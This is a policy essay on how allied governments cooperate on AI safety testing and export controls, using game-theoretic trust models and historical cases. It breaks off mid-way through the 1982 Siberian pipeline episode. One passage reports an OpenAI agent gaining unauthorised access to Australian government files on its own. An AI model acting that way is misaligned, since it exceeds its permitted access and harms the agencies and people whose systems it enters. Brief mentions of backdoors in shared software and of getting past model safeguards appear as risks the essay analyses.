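# Building a Coalition of Allied Governments for AI Safety, and How Unilateral Controls Can Alienate Partners

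## What allied governments need from one another on AI safety

International cooperation on AI safety means governments testing the most capable AI systems, sharing what they find and agreeing on limits. No single government has everything this requires. American companies build most of the leading systems, while Britain has the best-funded government body for testing them. Taiwanese factories make the chips with Dutch and Japanese equipment, and the European Union writes the law for one of the systems' largest markets. Each of these governments therefore has something the others want and can withhold it.

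A *unilateral control* is a restriction that one government imposes without its partners' agreement. It may keep a dangerous technology away from a rival, but it may also give those partners a reason to stop depending on the country that imposed it.

### Models, tests and export rules

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A general-purpose model that is good at writing software is usually also good at finding security flaws in it, so developers now keep some frontier models as *restricted models*, open only to approved users. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave its model Mythos to a group of American companies but withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding critical software flaws, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos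 de IA* (2026).

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or of what it will do under pressure. Testers might put a model into a simulated company network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes. Evaluation is harder with AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions without a person prompting each one. In Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. If the tester checks only that the booking went through, the agent passes even if it made an enormous mistake on the way. Testers have to read the whole record of its steps, and there is still no standard procedure for doing so.

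*Pre-release testing* means that a government body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. In Britain and the United States, this testing is voluntary for developers because neither country's testing body has regulatory power.

*Export controls* require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. An American company, for instance, needs one to ship its most powerful AI chips to China. The same law covers *deemed exports*, where nothing leaves the country. If an engineer with Indian citizenship works in California on a temporary visa and a colleague shows her controlled chip designs, American law treats that as an export to India. The company needs a licence if it would have needed one to send the designs there. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The June 2026 order, which barred foreign nationals from two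 of Anthropic's models, made nationality a factor in who may use a finished AI product.

Finally, an *extraterritorial rule* binds companies in other countries. The American foreign direct product rule is the usual example. A factory in Taiwan that makes an advanced chip with American tools or software may need an American licence to sell it to certain Chinese buyers, even if no American company is a party to the sale.

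### Who holds what

| Holder | What it holds | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most frontier models; the design of most AI chips | Foreign factories and machines, foreign customers, additional testers |
| Britain | The best-funded government testing body | Access to models, most of them American |
| Netherlands | The only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | American components, chipmakers as customers |
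| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals and equipment | Chipmakers as customers, foreign models |
| South Korea | Most of the specialised memory in AI chips | Dutch and Japanese equipment, American chip designers as customers |
| Taiwan | The factories that make nearly all leading AI chips | Imported machines, American designs and security support |
| European Union | The law of a market of about 450 million people | Models and chips from outside, information from developers |

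Of the things allies need from one another, AI models are the most concentrated in one country. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. The strongest competitors outside the United States are Chinese, so they don't meet an ally's need for a second supplier it can trust.

Chip production is spread across several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coating that those machines print on, and much of the equipment that applies it. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines and materials to make chips, largely to designs from the American company Nvidia. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.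 A chipmaker that loses any of these suppliers can't replace it within a year or two. A country as small as the Netherlands could therefore, in theory, veto American chip policy, but the dependence runs both ways. ASML's machines contain light sources built in California, and parts like these give the United States a basis for applying its extraterritorial rules to the machines.

The EU's asset is its AI Act, which applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer of general-purpose models that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The developer can decline to sell in Europe, but it would lose a great deal of money and Europeans would lose access to the model, so neither side can lightly threaten to end sales there.

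Britain is unusual in having built an agency to test AI models before it had many of its own to test. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute it set up in 2023, is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. But the institute relies on access to models developed by others. In October 2026, when Britain had just regained access to unreleased American models, a reporter asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how long it would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said, but added that he was very confident about the latest generation.

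The United States also benefits from this arrangement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. British civil servants have therefore been finding faults in American products before American customers encountered them.

### The American testing body

CAISI, the American counterpart, is a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for fiscal 2026 and each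 of the two years before.

Other estimates give a similar ratio. *AI oversight*, an opinion piece in Mint, puts UK AISI's funding at about £66 million a year, or roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Transformer reports that UK AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The estimates may cover different years or different funding, but the choice between them matters little.

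The funding gap between UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, may widen. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists £120 million for UK AISI in Britain's autumn package, though how much that adds per year depends on how long the money has to last. In Washington, the House science committee has unanimously advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right number. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee in July that CAISI could use more money because the people who can do this work earn far more in private companies.

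Besides its money troubles, CAISI has been through two name changes. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department took "safety" out of the name in 2025, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* notes, and in 2026 the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The second change fits President Trump's September order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes.

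CAISI has also gone through directors quickly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) identifies NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as the acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

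Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI, so the account rests on them. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect that a testing body closer to the president will have more standing and perhaps more money. The second view is plausible, because Transformer complains that nobody has to listen to CAISI, which tested Anthropic's models but had only a peripheral part in the decision behind the June 2026 order.

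CAISI continues to test, and Transformer rates its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. The developers' documents don't credit CAISI with finding any vulnerabilities, but that doesn't prove much, because developers choose what to print there and CAISI may have reported findings privately. Outsiders can't check, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments.

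A government can rely on a partner's tests only if it knows what the partner tested and what it found. CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests, so Britain may well see results that the public doesn't. Other allies have less information. Even the rules for testing are hard to obtain. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

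### Why one country's tests and rules leave gaps

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as one of the first known cases of an AI agent breaking into a public agency on its own. Acting alone, Australia could not have insisted on testing the model first, because the model was in another country and belonged to a company there. It could apply Australian law only after the breach. The people best placed to catch the problem early were in the United States, but American testers have no particular reason to try a model on Australian government systems.

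Rules have similar gaps. The EU can fine a developer that sells a model in Europe, but that doesn't stop a criminal elsewhere from using a different model to attack a European hospital. An American licence requirement can stop an American company from serving a customer abroad, but a Chinese developer can still publish a comparable model for anyone to download, and no government can recall the copies.

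Britain's recent experience offers some evidence that governments need their allies' help against AI-enabled attacks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline. He also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). However, the authorities had not determined who was behind the attack on the department (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The attacker may have been in Britain rather than abroad, so the attack is weaker evidence than it first appears.

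Acting alone still has advantages. One government can move in days, while Burnham concedes that the world can't wait for the November 2027 summit at which he hopes to sign an agreement. Sharing a dangerous model also raises the risk of theft, since each extra organisation that holds it is another place to steal it from. In September, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI, saying it wanted to be sure that American models were secure before partners received them.

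That argument supports sharing in a careful order, but to learn what a model does in Canberra or Seoul, the United States still needs people there who know the model and are willing to report back. Many governments have nobody who could do this. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's offer to share UK AISI's expertise with them, but British testers can only help with models they can access.

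### Chronology, 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with rules that also bind foreign companies.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches UK AISI.
- November 2024: Ten government testing bodies form the International Network.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into tiers for chip exports; the Trump administration drops it in May.
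- May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- 12 June 2026: The June 2026 order bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 2026: G7 leaders discuss a "trusted partners" scheme, the subject of iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.
- September 2026: The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before American authorities have reviewed them.
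- October 2026: The administration reverses that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.
- December 2026: G20 leaders are due in Miami, where Washington plans to press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as reported by Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*.

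## How trust enters a partner's decision to cooperate

When allies cooperate on AI safety, each gives something up before it knows how the other will behave. If British testers show American colleagues how they got past a model's safeguards, they can't take the knowledge back. If a Dutch hospital group builds its cyber defences around an American model, it can't replace that model in a week. Political scientists who model trust treat it as a belief about what the other side will do in such a position. This belief can be strong or weak, and it changes with evidence.

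### What each side stands to lose

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists four risks for a government that shares safety work with a partner. Joint safety research may make AI systems in general more capable of dangerous things. It may help the partner more than the government that shares. It may expose secrets unrelated to AI, because testers who want to know whether a model could attack a power grid need to know how the grid is defended. It also gives people access that they could abuse, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

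Some test methods are sensitive, even though sharing them looks safer than sharing models. Testers use *elicitation techniques* to draw out a model's best possible performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers now build into their products. A technique for measuring a dangerous skill can therefore also increase it. Even a plain numerical test gives anyone who wants to build a model with that skill a score to aim for.

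Bucknall and colleagues had rivals such as the United States and China in mind. An ally is much less likely to plant a backdoor, but it can still be careless. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) describes American concern that some EU countries monitor and enforce technology controls less strictly than others. Advanced chips may reach a forbidden buyer, or an intermediary may give unapproved users access. Thieves may also copy a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and then run the model themselves.

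The government that depends on a partner faces a different risk, that the partner may change its mind. Calcara and Meyers think American export controls now serve three purposes: keeping technology from adversaries, preserving the lead of American industry and providing something to trade in negotiations. An ally can plan around controls aimed at adversaries, since it knows it isn't one, but not around controls that may be traded away. European leaders fear that a deal between Washington and Beijing, negotiated without them, could change the rules they live under.

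### Abandonment and entrapment

Military alliances raise a similar problem. In the standard account, *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) argued that every ally fears both *abandonment*, in which its partner fails to keep a promise, and *entrapment*, in which it is dragged into the partner's conflict over interests it doesn't share, or shares only in part. Snyder credited the two concepts to Michael Mandelbaum and showed how reducing one risk can increase the other. A state that commits itself firmly has less reason to fear abandonment, but its ally may grow more aggressive, and the state has given up some of its other options. A vague commitment preserves bargaining power over the ally but risks driving it away.

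For a country that relies on American AI, abandonment would mean losing access to a model or chips. Entrapment would mean having to join American restrictions on China and then suffering China's retaliation. If the Dutch government copied every American restriction, a cut-off would be less likely, but Dutch companies would be tied to a dispute that Washington may escalate or settle without asking them.

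The ally that needs the other more has to do the reassuring. Before 1914, in Snyder's account, France was in the weaker bargaining position with Russia and won it over by promising more. With Britain, France was in the stronger position and strengthened the tie by getting the British to promise more. A government can likewise be in a weak position on AI models and a strong one on chipmaking equipment, which is a reason to negotiate the two together.

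Snyder also thought that these fears are worst when states have several possible allies to choose from. When two superpowers dominate, the smaller allies have no alternative partner. He argued that NATO members could quarrel so persistently in the early 1980s because the alliance would hold anyway. Frontier models in 2026 come mostly from two countries, so by Snyder's reasoning American allies will probably complain a great deal about access but mostly stay allied.

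There is less evidence for entrapment than the theory might suggest. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* concludes that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought for an ally that took risks because an American commitment had emboldened it. Weaker forms did occur, as when concern for its reputation with allies, or a willingness to treat their interests as its own, helped draw the United States into Korea, Vietnam and Libya. But this evidence is about the stronger partner, and it doesn't settle how often a weaker partner gets pulled into the stronger one's disputes, which is what a country dependent on American AI would want to know.

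### How a supplier gains power over its users

The allies Snyder describes depend on each other's armies. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how ordinary business can produce a similar dependence without anyone planning it. They describe the world economy as a set of networks, made up of *nodes*, such as banks or computers, and the *ties* between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because the other users are there. Over time a few nodes become hubs that carry most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can then use it against others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

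Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways of doing this. The *panopticon effect* lets a government collect information that passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers could observe everyone else. The *chokepoint effect* lets a government cut others off from the hub.

A government that controls a hub also needs an agency and laws that let it give orders. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, with the internet. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it, as long as they agreed with one another. The United States could monitor the internet even when its allies objected, but it had no legal means of making American companies cut other countries off.

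A developer that runs a frontier model on its own servers can be a hub both for gathering information about users and for cutting them off. When a ministry asks an American model to look for flaws in its software, it sends the software to an American company, and the answer is a list of the ministry's weak points. The June 2026 order showed that export control law can be used to cut users off.

Farrell and Newman say this power has limits. The oil market has so many sellers that no single one works as a chokepoint, and AI may come to resemble it wherever a freely downloadable model is good enough. Users also stay in a network only while its benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks. Rivals such as China and Russia will try to insulate themselves, but Farrell and Newman expect faster change if American allies start to leave, because allies control important nodes of their own and could credibly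 build substitutes. They credit this point to an earlier article by Drezner. Allies would first have to conclude that American behaviour conflicts with their core interests. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Europe began looking for ways to finance trade outside the American system, though Farrell and Newman thought the practical effect might be limited in the short term.

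### Why cooperation can last

None of this explains why allies cooperate at all when each could gain by cheating. Game theorists usually answer with the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose that two governments decide every year whether to share all their test findings or to hold some back. Each gets one of four payoffs:

- **T**, the temptation: it holds back while the other shares (5 points).
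- **R**, the reward: both share (3 points).
- **P**, the punishment: both hold back (1 point).
- **S**, the sucker's payoff: it shares while the other holds back (0 points).

In a single year, a government does better by holding back, whatever the other government does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other holds back. Both therefore hold back and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

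The outcome can change if they expect to meet again. Let δ (delta) be the weight on the future, meaning how much a point next year is worth compared with a point today. Suppose also that both follow a rule called *grim trigger*: share until the other side holds back once, then never share again. A government that always shares gets R every year, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A government that cheats gets T this year and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1−δ). Sharing is at least as good as cheating when

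δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a government gains by cheating once, and the bottom is how much its payoff then drops when the other side stops sharing. *Repeated Games*, a chapter with worked computer code, uses the same values for the four payoffs, which give (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. If δ is 0.5, sharing and cheating are both worth 6 points. If δ is 0.8, sharing is worth 15 and cheating 9. If δ is 0.3, sharing is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

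δ depends on both patience and the chance that the arrangement will still exist next year. An official who values next year at 0.9 of this year, and gives the agreement a 60% chance of surviving until then, has a δ of 0.54 and should share. If the chance of survival drops to 50%, δ falls to 0.45 and the official does better by cheating. Frequent changes of policy or personnel can therefore undermine cooperation even when everyone means well.

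The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If a new model makes exclusive knowledge much more valuable and T rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A country with an alternative supplier suffers less from a breakdown, so its P might rise from 1 to 2 and its threshold from 0.5 to 0.67, making it quicker to walk away.

Experiments provide decent support for the basic mechanism. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play prisoner's dilemma games that could end at random after any round, and compared them with games of fixed length. The prospect of future rounds made players behave much less opportunistically, and the size of the effect was close to what theory predicts. Governments have a harder task than these players, though, because they often can't see whether a partner has shared everything it found.

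A high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, according to the university notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If each government expects the other never to share, neither gains by sharing alone.

A government needs less trust in its partner to start cooperating when the alliance is worth more over the long run. Suppose it doesn't know whether its partner follows grim trigger or always holds back. With δ at 0.6, sharing gains it 1 point if the partner follows grim trigger and loses it 1 point otherwise, so it should share only if it thinks grim trigger is at least 50% likely. With δ at 0.8, the gain is 6 points and the possible loss is still 1, so a one-in-seven chance is enough.

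### How a government can earn trust

A government can't convince a partner that it is reliable just by saying so, because an unreliable government would say the same. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that a government can reassure a partner with a *costly signal*, an act whose losses or risks an untrustworthy government would not accept, if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

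For example, suppose that lasting cooperation is worth 3 points to a trustworthy government but only 1 point to an untrustworthy one, which plans to exploit the relationship and expects it to end soon. Both would give up half a point to make a gesture of goodwill, so that gesture wouldn't help a partner tell them apart. Neither would give up 4 points. Only the trustworthy government would give up 2 points, so its partner would have reason to trust it if it did.

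A government gives up almost nothing by signing a joint statement at a summit. If Congress passed a law requiring a year's notice before the United States cut off an ally's access to a model, the law would constrain an administration that wanted to use access as a threat much more than one that didn't. An ally could send a signal of its own by building a secure facility to American specifications and letting American inspectors in. The drawback of the notice law is that a model may turn out to be too dangerous to leave available for a year. The law would need an exception for emergencies, but the wider the exception, the less the law would reassure allies.

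In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Their results make it more plausible that costly gestures build trust, but don't show how large a gesture a government needs to make.

Strict reciprocity, where each side returns exactly what it gets, is a popular way to manage such relationships. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* uses a model to suggest that it can produce cooperation now but reduce trust later. For example, an ally that will lose access the day it leaks anything has good reason to behave whatever its intentions are, so its good behaviour doesn't reveal much about them. We learn more about a partner's intentions when it has some unsupervised access and doesn't abuse it.

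### When a partner pays for an alternative

*Hedging* means paying for another supplier or capability in case a partner cuts off access. The following illustrative calculation uses round figures that don't describe any actual country.

Suppose a country would lose $20 billion if it suddenly lost access to American frontier models, because companies and public services would have to stop work and rebuild their systems. An alternative that prevented this loss would cost $1 billion a year. The country should build the alternative if the yearly chance of a cut-off is greater than 5%, since 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion.

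The country now needs to estimate that chance and update the estimate each year. Statisticians often use a *Beta distribution* for this. Its two numbers express the country's experience as an equivalent count of years with a cut-off and years without one. The estimate is the first number divided by the sum of both. The country adds 1 to the first number after a year with a cut-off, or to the second after a year without one.

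Two countries might both estimate a 1% chance that a partner will cut them off in a given year. One holds that estimate firmly, as Beta(1, 99), which is equivalent to watching the partner for a hundred years, while the other holds it weakly, as Beta(0.1, 9.9), which is equivalent to only ten. The partner then cuts both of them off once.

| | Firm opinion | Weak opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off | 1/100 = 1% | 0.1/10 = 1% |
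| After one cut-off | 2/101 ≈ 2% | 1.1/11 = 10% |
| Expected yearly loss afterwards | About $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Builds a $1 billion alternative? | No | Yes |

Before the cut-off, the two countries would have given the same estimate of how likely it was. Afterwards, one carries on as before while the other looks for a new supplier. So an official who sees a close ally accept a restriction calmly can't conclude that other partners will do the same.

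The damage also takes a long time to repair. The country with the weak opinion needs twelve years without a cut-off before its estimate drops below 5% again, and by then it has probably built the alternative. The country with the firm opinion would change its mind only after cut-offs in five successive years.

It isn't obvious which opinion a real ally holds. Britain has been a military partner of the United States for many decades but has had access to American frontier models for only about three years. A British official who thinks the long alliance is the relevant record will react mildly to a cut-off, while a colleague who thinks AI is a separate matter will react strongly, and neither is irrational. They may also disagree about whether Washington's short-lived request to keep new models from UK AISI was a cut-off or a delay.

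The 5% threshold depends on how much of the loss the alternative would prevent and on its net cost. If the alternative would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. If it would prevent the whole loss and also create domestic industry worth $400 million a year, its net cost is $600 million and the threshold falls to 3%. The Beta calculation is weaker where an election can suddenly change the underlying chance, because it assumes that chance stays the same from year to year.

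### Partners with no alternative, and partners who need no trust

Some countries can't hedge at a reasonable price. If a full substitute for American models and chips costs $30 billion a year and a cut-off would cost $20 billion, a country shouldn't build one even if it is certain of being cut off. Europe is richer than most, but Calcara and Meyers put its share of the world's AI computing power at 4%. To become more independent, the EU plans to support up to five AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, but these will probably rely heavily on American-designed chips. Europe also needs foreign technology in the short term to make its companies more productive.

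This objection is sound, and it means that an ally's continued purchases are poor evidence of its trust. But a government without a full alternative can still take smaller steps. It can keep a downloadable model ready for essential services or sign with two American providers instead of one. It can also share less, which takes no effort and may be hard for Washington to notice. Sharing less may be the worse outcome for a coalition on AI safety, because the United States would keep the ally as a customer but lose its help with testing.

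Another objection is that shared interests can lead governments to cooperate without trust. Bucknall and colleagues cite an example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The Americans didn't need to trust the Soviets, because both countries benefited from fewer accidental explosions. In the repeated game, the payoff for cheating (T) was no higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), so neither side gained by cheating. Warning an ally about a flaw in software that both countries use is similar.

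Checks can also replace some trust. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory to observe it, using only sensors of an agreed type and resolution. Early trials suggest that testers can likewise evaluate a model in a secure environment that keeps the test data private. These methods help with a single exchange, but an ally that plans to rely on a model for ten years can't verify today what an American president will do in year six. It can only estimate that, so the shared-interest objection is much stronger for safety information than for access to models.

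The government that shares a model may also have good reason for caution. Suppose, again for illustration, that fixing the faults an ally's testers find early would save $200 million a year, and that theft of the model would cost $10 billion. Sharing makes sense only if it raises the yearly chance of theft by less than 2 percentage points. Each further ally adds a similar risk, but its testers will probably find fewer new faults. A free-riding ally, which reads the results of others' tests but never pays for its own, adds risk without adding any findings. Refusing such an ally isn't necessarily a betrayal. The refusal would do less harm if the government said which security measures or contributions would change its answer, since the ally would then have less reason to see the refusal as bad faith.

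### How to tell hedging from talk

Governments have reasons to exaggerate their intention to leave. The threat may win them better terms, and "sovereignty" is popular with voters and with domestic companies that want subsidies. An ally can also look disloyal when it isn't. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that weaker allies in a crisis often consult widely and offer inducements to the adversary because they want to keep the alliance, even though this can look like weaker commitment.

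The best evidence is therefore behaviour that would be wasteful unless the government really expected trouble.

| What to look at | Could easily be talk | Suggests real hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A target or a fund that pays nothing out | Yearly payments that continue after access returns |
| Independence | A new data centre full of the partner's chips | A system that keeps working when engineers disconnect the partner's products |
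| Use | A pilot project in one ministry | Banks and hospitals moving daily work to a product that is somewhat worse |
| Contracts | Complaints alongside long purchase commitments | Shorter contracts, a second supplier, penalties for suspension |
| Timing | A plan that existed before the cut-off | Spending that rises after it, and rises most in the countries it affected |

Timing is the most informative of these because it helps with the hardest problem, that countries also subsidise their own technology for ordinary economic reasons. If spending in countries that lost access rises no faster than in similar countries that kept it, the cut-off probably didn't cause the increase. As Calcara and Meyers described it in April 2026, European policy was mixed by this standard. The EU was funding its own computing centres, while European commitments to buy large volumes of American AI chips remained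 in place.

We can also run the hedging calculation in reverse, using what a country spends on protection to infer the minimum chance it assigns to a cut-off. If it pays $1 billion a year for protection against a $20 billion loss, and gets nothing else for the money, it must think the chance is at least 5% a year. If it pays $100 million for equally good protection, we can infer only that it thinks the chance is at least 0.5%, even if its ministers say the country must never depend on anyone again.

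## What earlier technology controls did to alliances

Nobody can yet observe how allies respond to AI restrictions over ten years, so the hedging calculation had to use invented figures. We can, however, observe how they responded to older controls. The United States stopped sharing most nuclear knowledge with Britain in 1946, tried to stop European companies from equipping a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, and put commercial satellites back on its list of weapons in 1999. For much of this period it also ran CoCom, a joint system of export controls, with its allies. For each case we can ask what the allies had reason to expect, what Washington restricted, how the allies responded, what was lost and how it ended.

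### Nuclear secrets, 1943–1958

The British government was the first to hold back from nuclear cooperation. In 1941 its scientists were ahead, and it showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint bomb project, according to the historian Andrew Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, didn't want to leave the work to the Americans. He wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy". A year later the American project had overtaken the British one, and the Americans became reluctant to cooperate.

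The two governments settled the matter in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling others about it (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*). Their promise to share information with each other was narrower. According to the terms quoted in Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange everything, but information about building and running large plants would be shared only under case-by-case arrangements.

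In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill went further and agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after the war until both sides ended it. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this second promise. Congress didn't learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013), so it passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 without knowing what the president had promised the British.

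The Act made it a crime, punishable by death, to pass on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information. The original bill had allowed some exchange with other countries. Then, in February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Prime Minister Attlee appealed to a November 1945 memorandum in which he and President Truman had called for "full and effective cooperation". Truman replied that the words covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him they might mean helping Britain build a plutonium reactor.

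Britain responded in January 1947, when a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told them that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly. Britain also had uranium, because a July 1946 arrangement gave each country half of all new ore. Britain's share piled up unused while the American programme ran short, and Washington reopened talks. A January 1948 deal gave the United States most of the ore and ended the British veto over the use of the bomb. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas. Arneson concedes that the Americans then shared less than the British wanted, and blames the Act.

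Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build one. Though nearly bankrupt, it had paid to rediscover things its ally already knew. The Act probably wasn't the only cause, since British officials were already planning plutonium production in September 1945, eleven months before Truman signed it. Brown attributes the British bomb to fear of the Soviet Union, distrust of the United States and a wish to remain a great power, and only the distrust owes much to the Act.

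American fears of leaks were well founded. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, gave the Soviet Union material he acquired at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Brown thinks this largely explains the Soviet test of 1949. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington until 1948, later defected to Moscow. If the Americans had kept sharing everything after 1946, some of it would very likely have reached the Soviets too. But the Act could only protect later work, because the wartime secrets had already leaked.

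U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) loosened the rules slightly by allowing some restricted data to go to other countries. The larger change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable. Britain's Prime Minister Macmillan proposed pooling the two countries' efforts, and they signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in 1958. U.S. Congress' *United States Code · Title 42* now lets the president share certain atomic information with allies that make "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. For help with weapon design, the ally must also have made substantial progress of its own. Britain had therefore regained access partly by building what the Americans had refused to share.

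### The Siberian pipeline, 1981–1982

In 1981 West European companies were preparing to equip a 3,000-mile pipeline that would triple Soviet gas exports to their countries. The Reagan administration thought the gas would make its allies vulnerable to Soviet threats and earn Moscow money to buy Western technology. The Europeans wanted to depend less on Middle Eastern oil, and their factories needed the orders. In *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress, Hardt and Gold (1982) put possible equipment sales for this and other Soviet pipelines at $10–15 billion.

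The allies had signed contracts, but no American promise comparable to the Quebec Agreement. Most of the pipeline's compressors, which push the gas along, relied on rotors designed by General Electric. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from supplying the pipeline, and General Electric lost a licence for $175 million of parts. The State Department opposed extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees while it was still trying to win the allies over, as the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982) records. Reagan extended it anyway on 18 June 1982. Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company that could make the rotors in France under a General Electric licence, now needed Washington's permission to sell them to the Soviet Union. Reagan's statement (Reagan Library, 1982) gives reconciliation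 in Poland as the objective and doesn't mention the pipeline.

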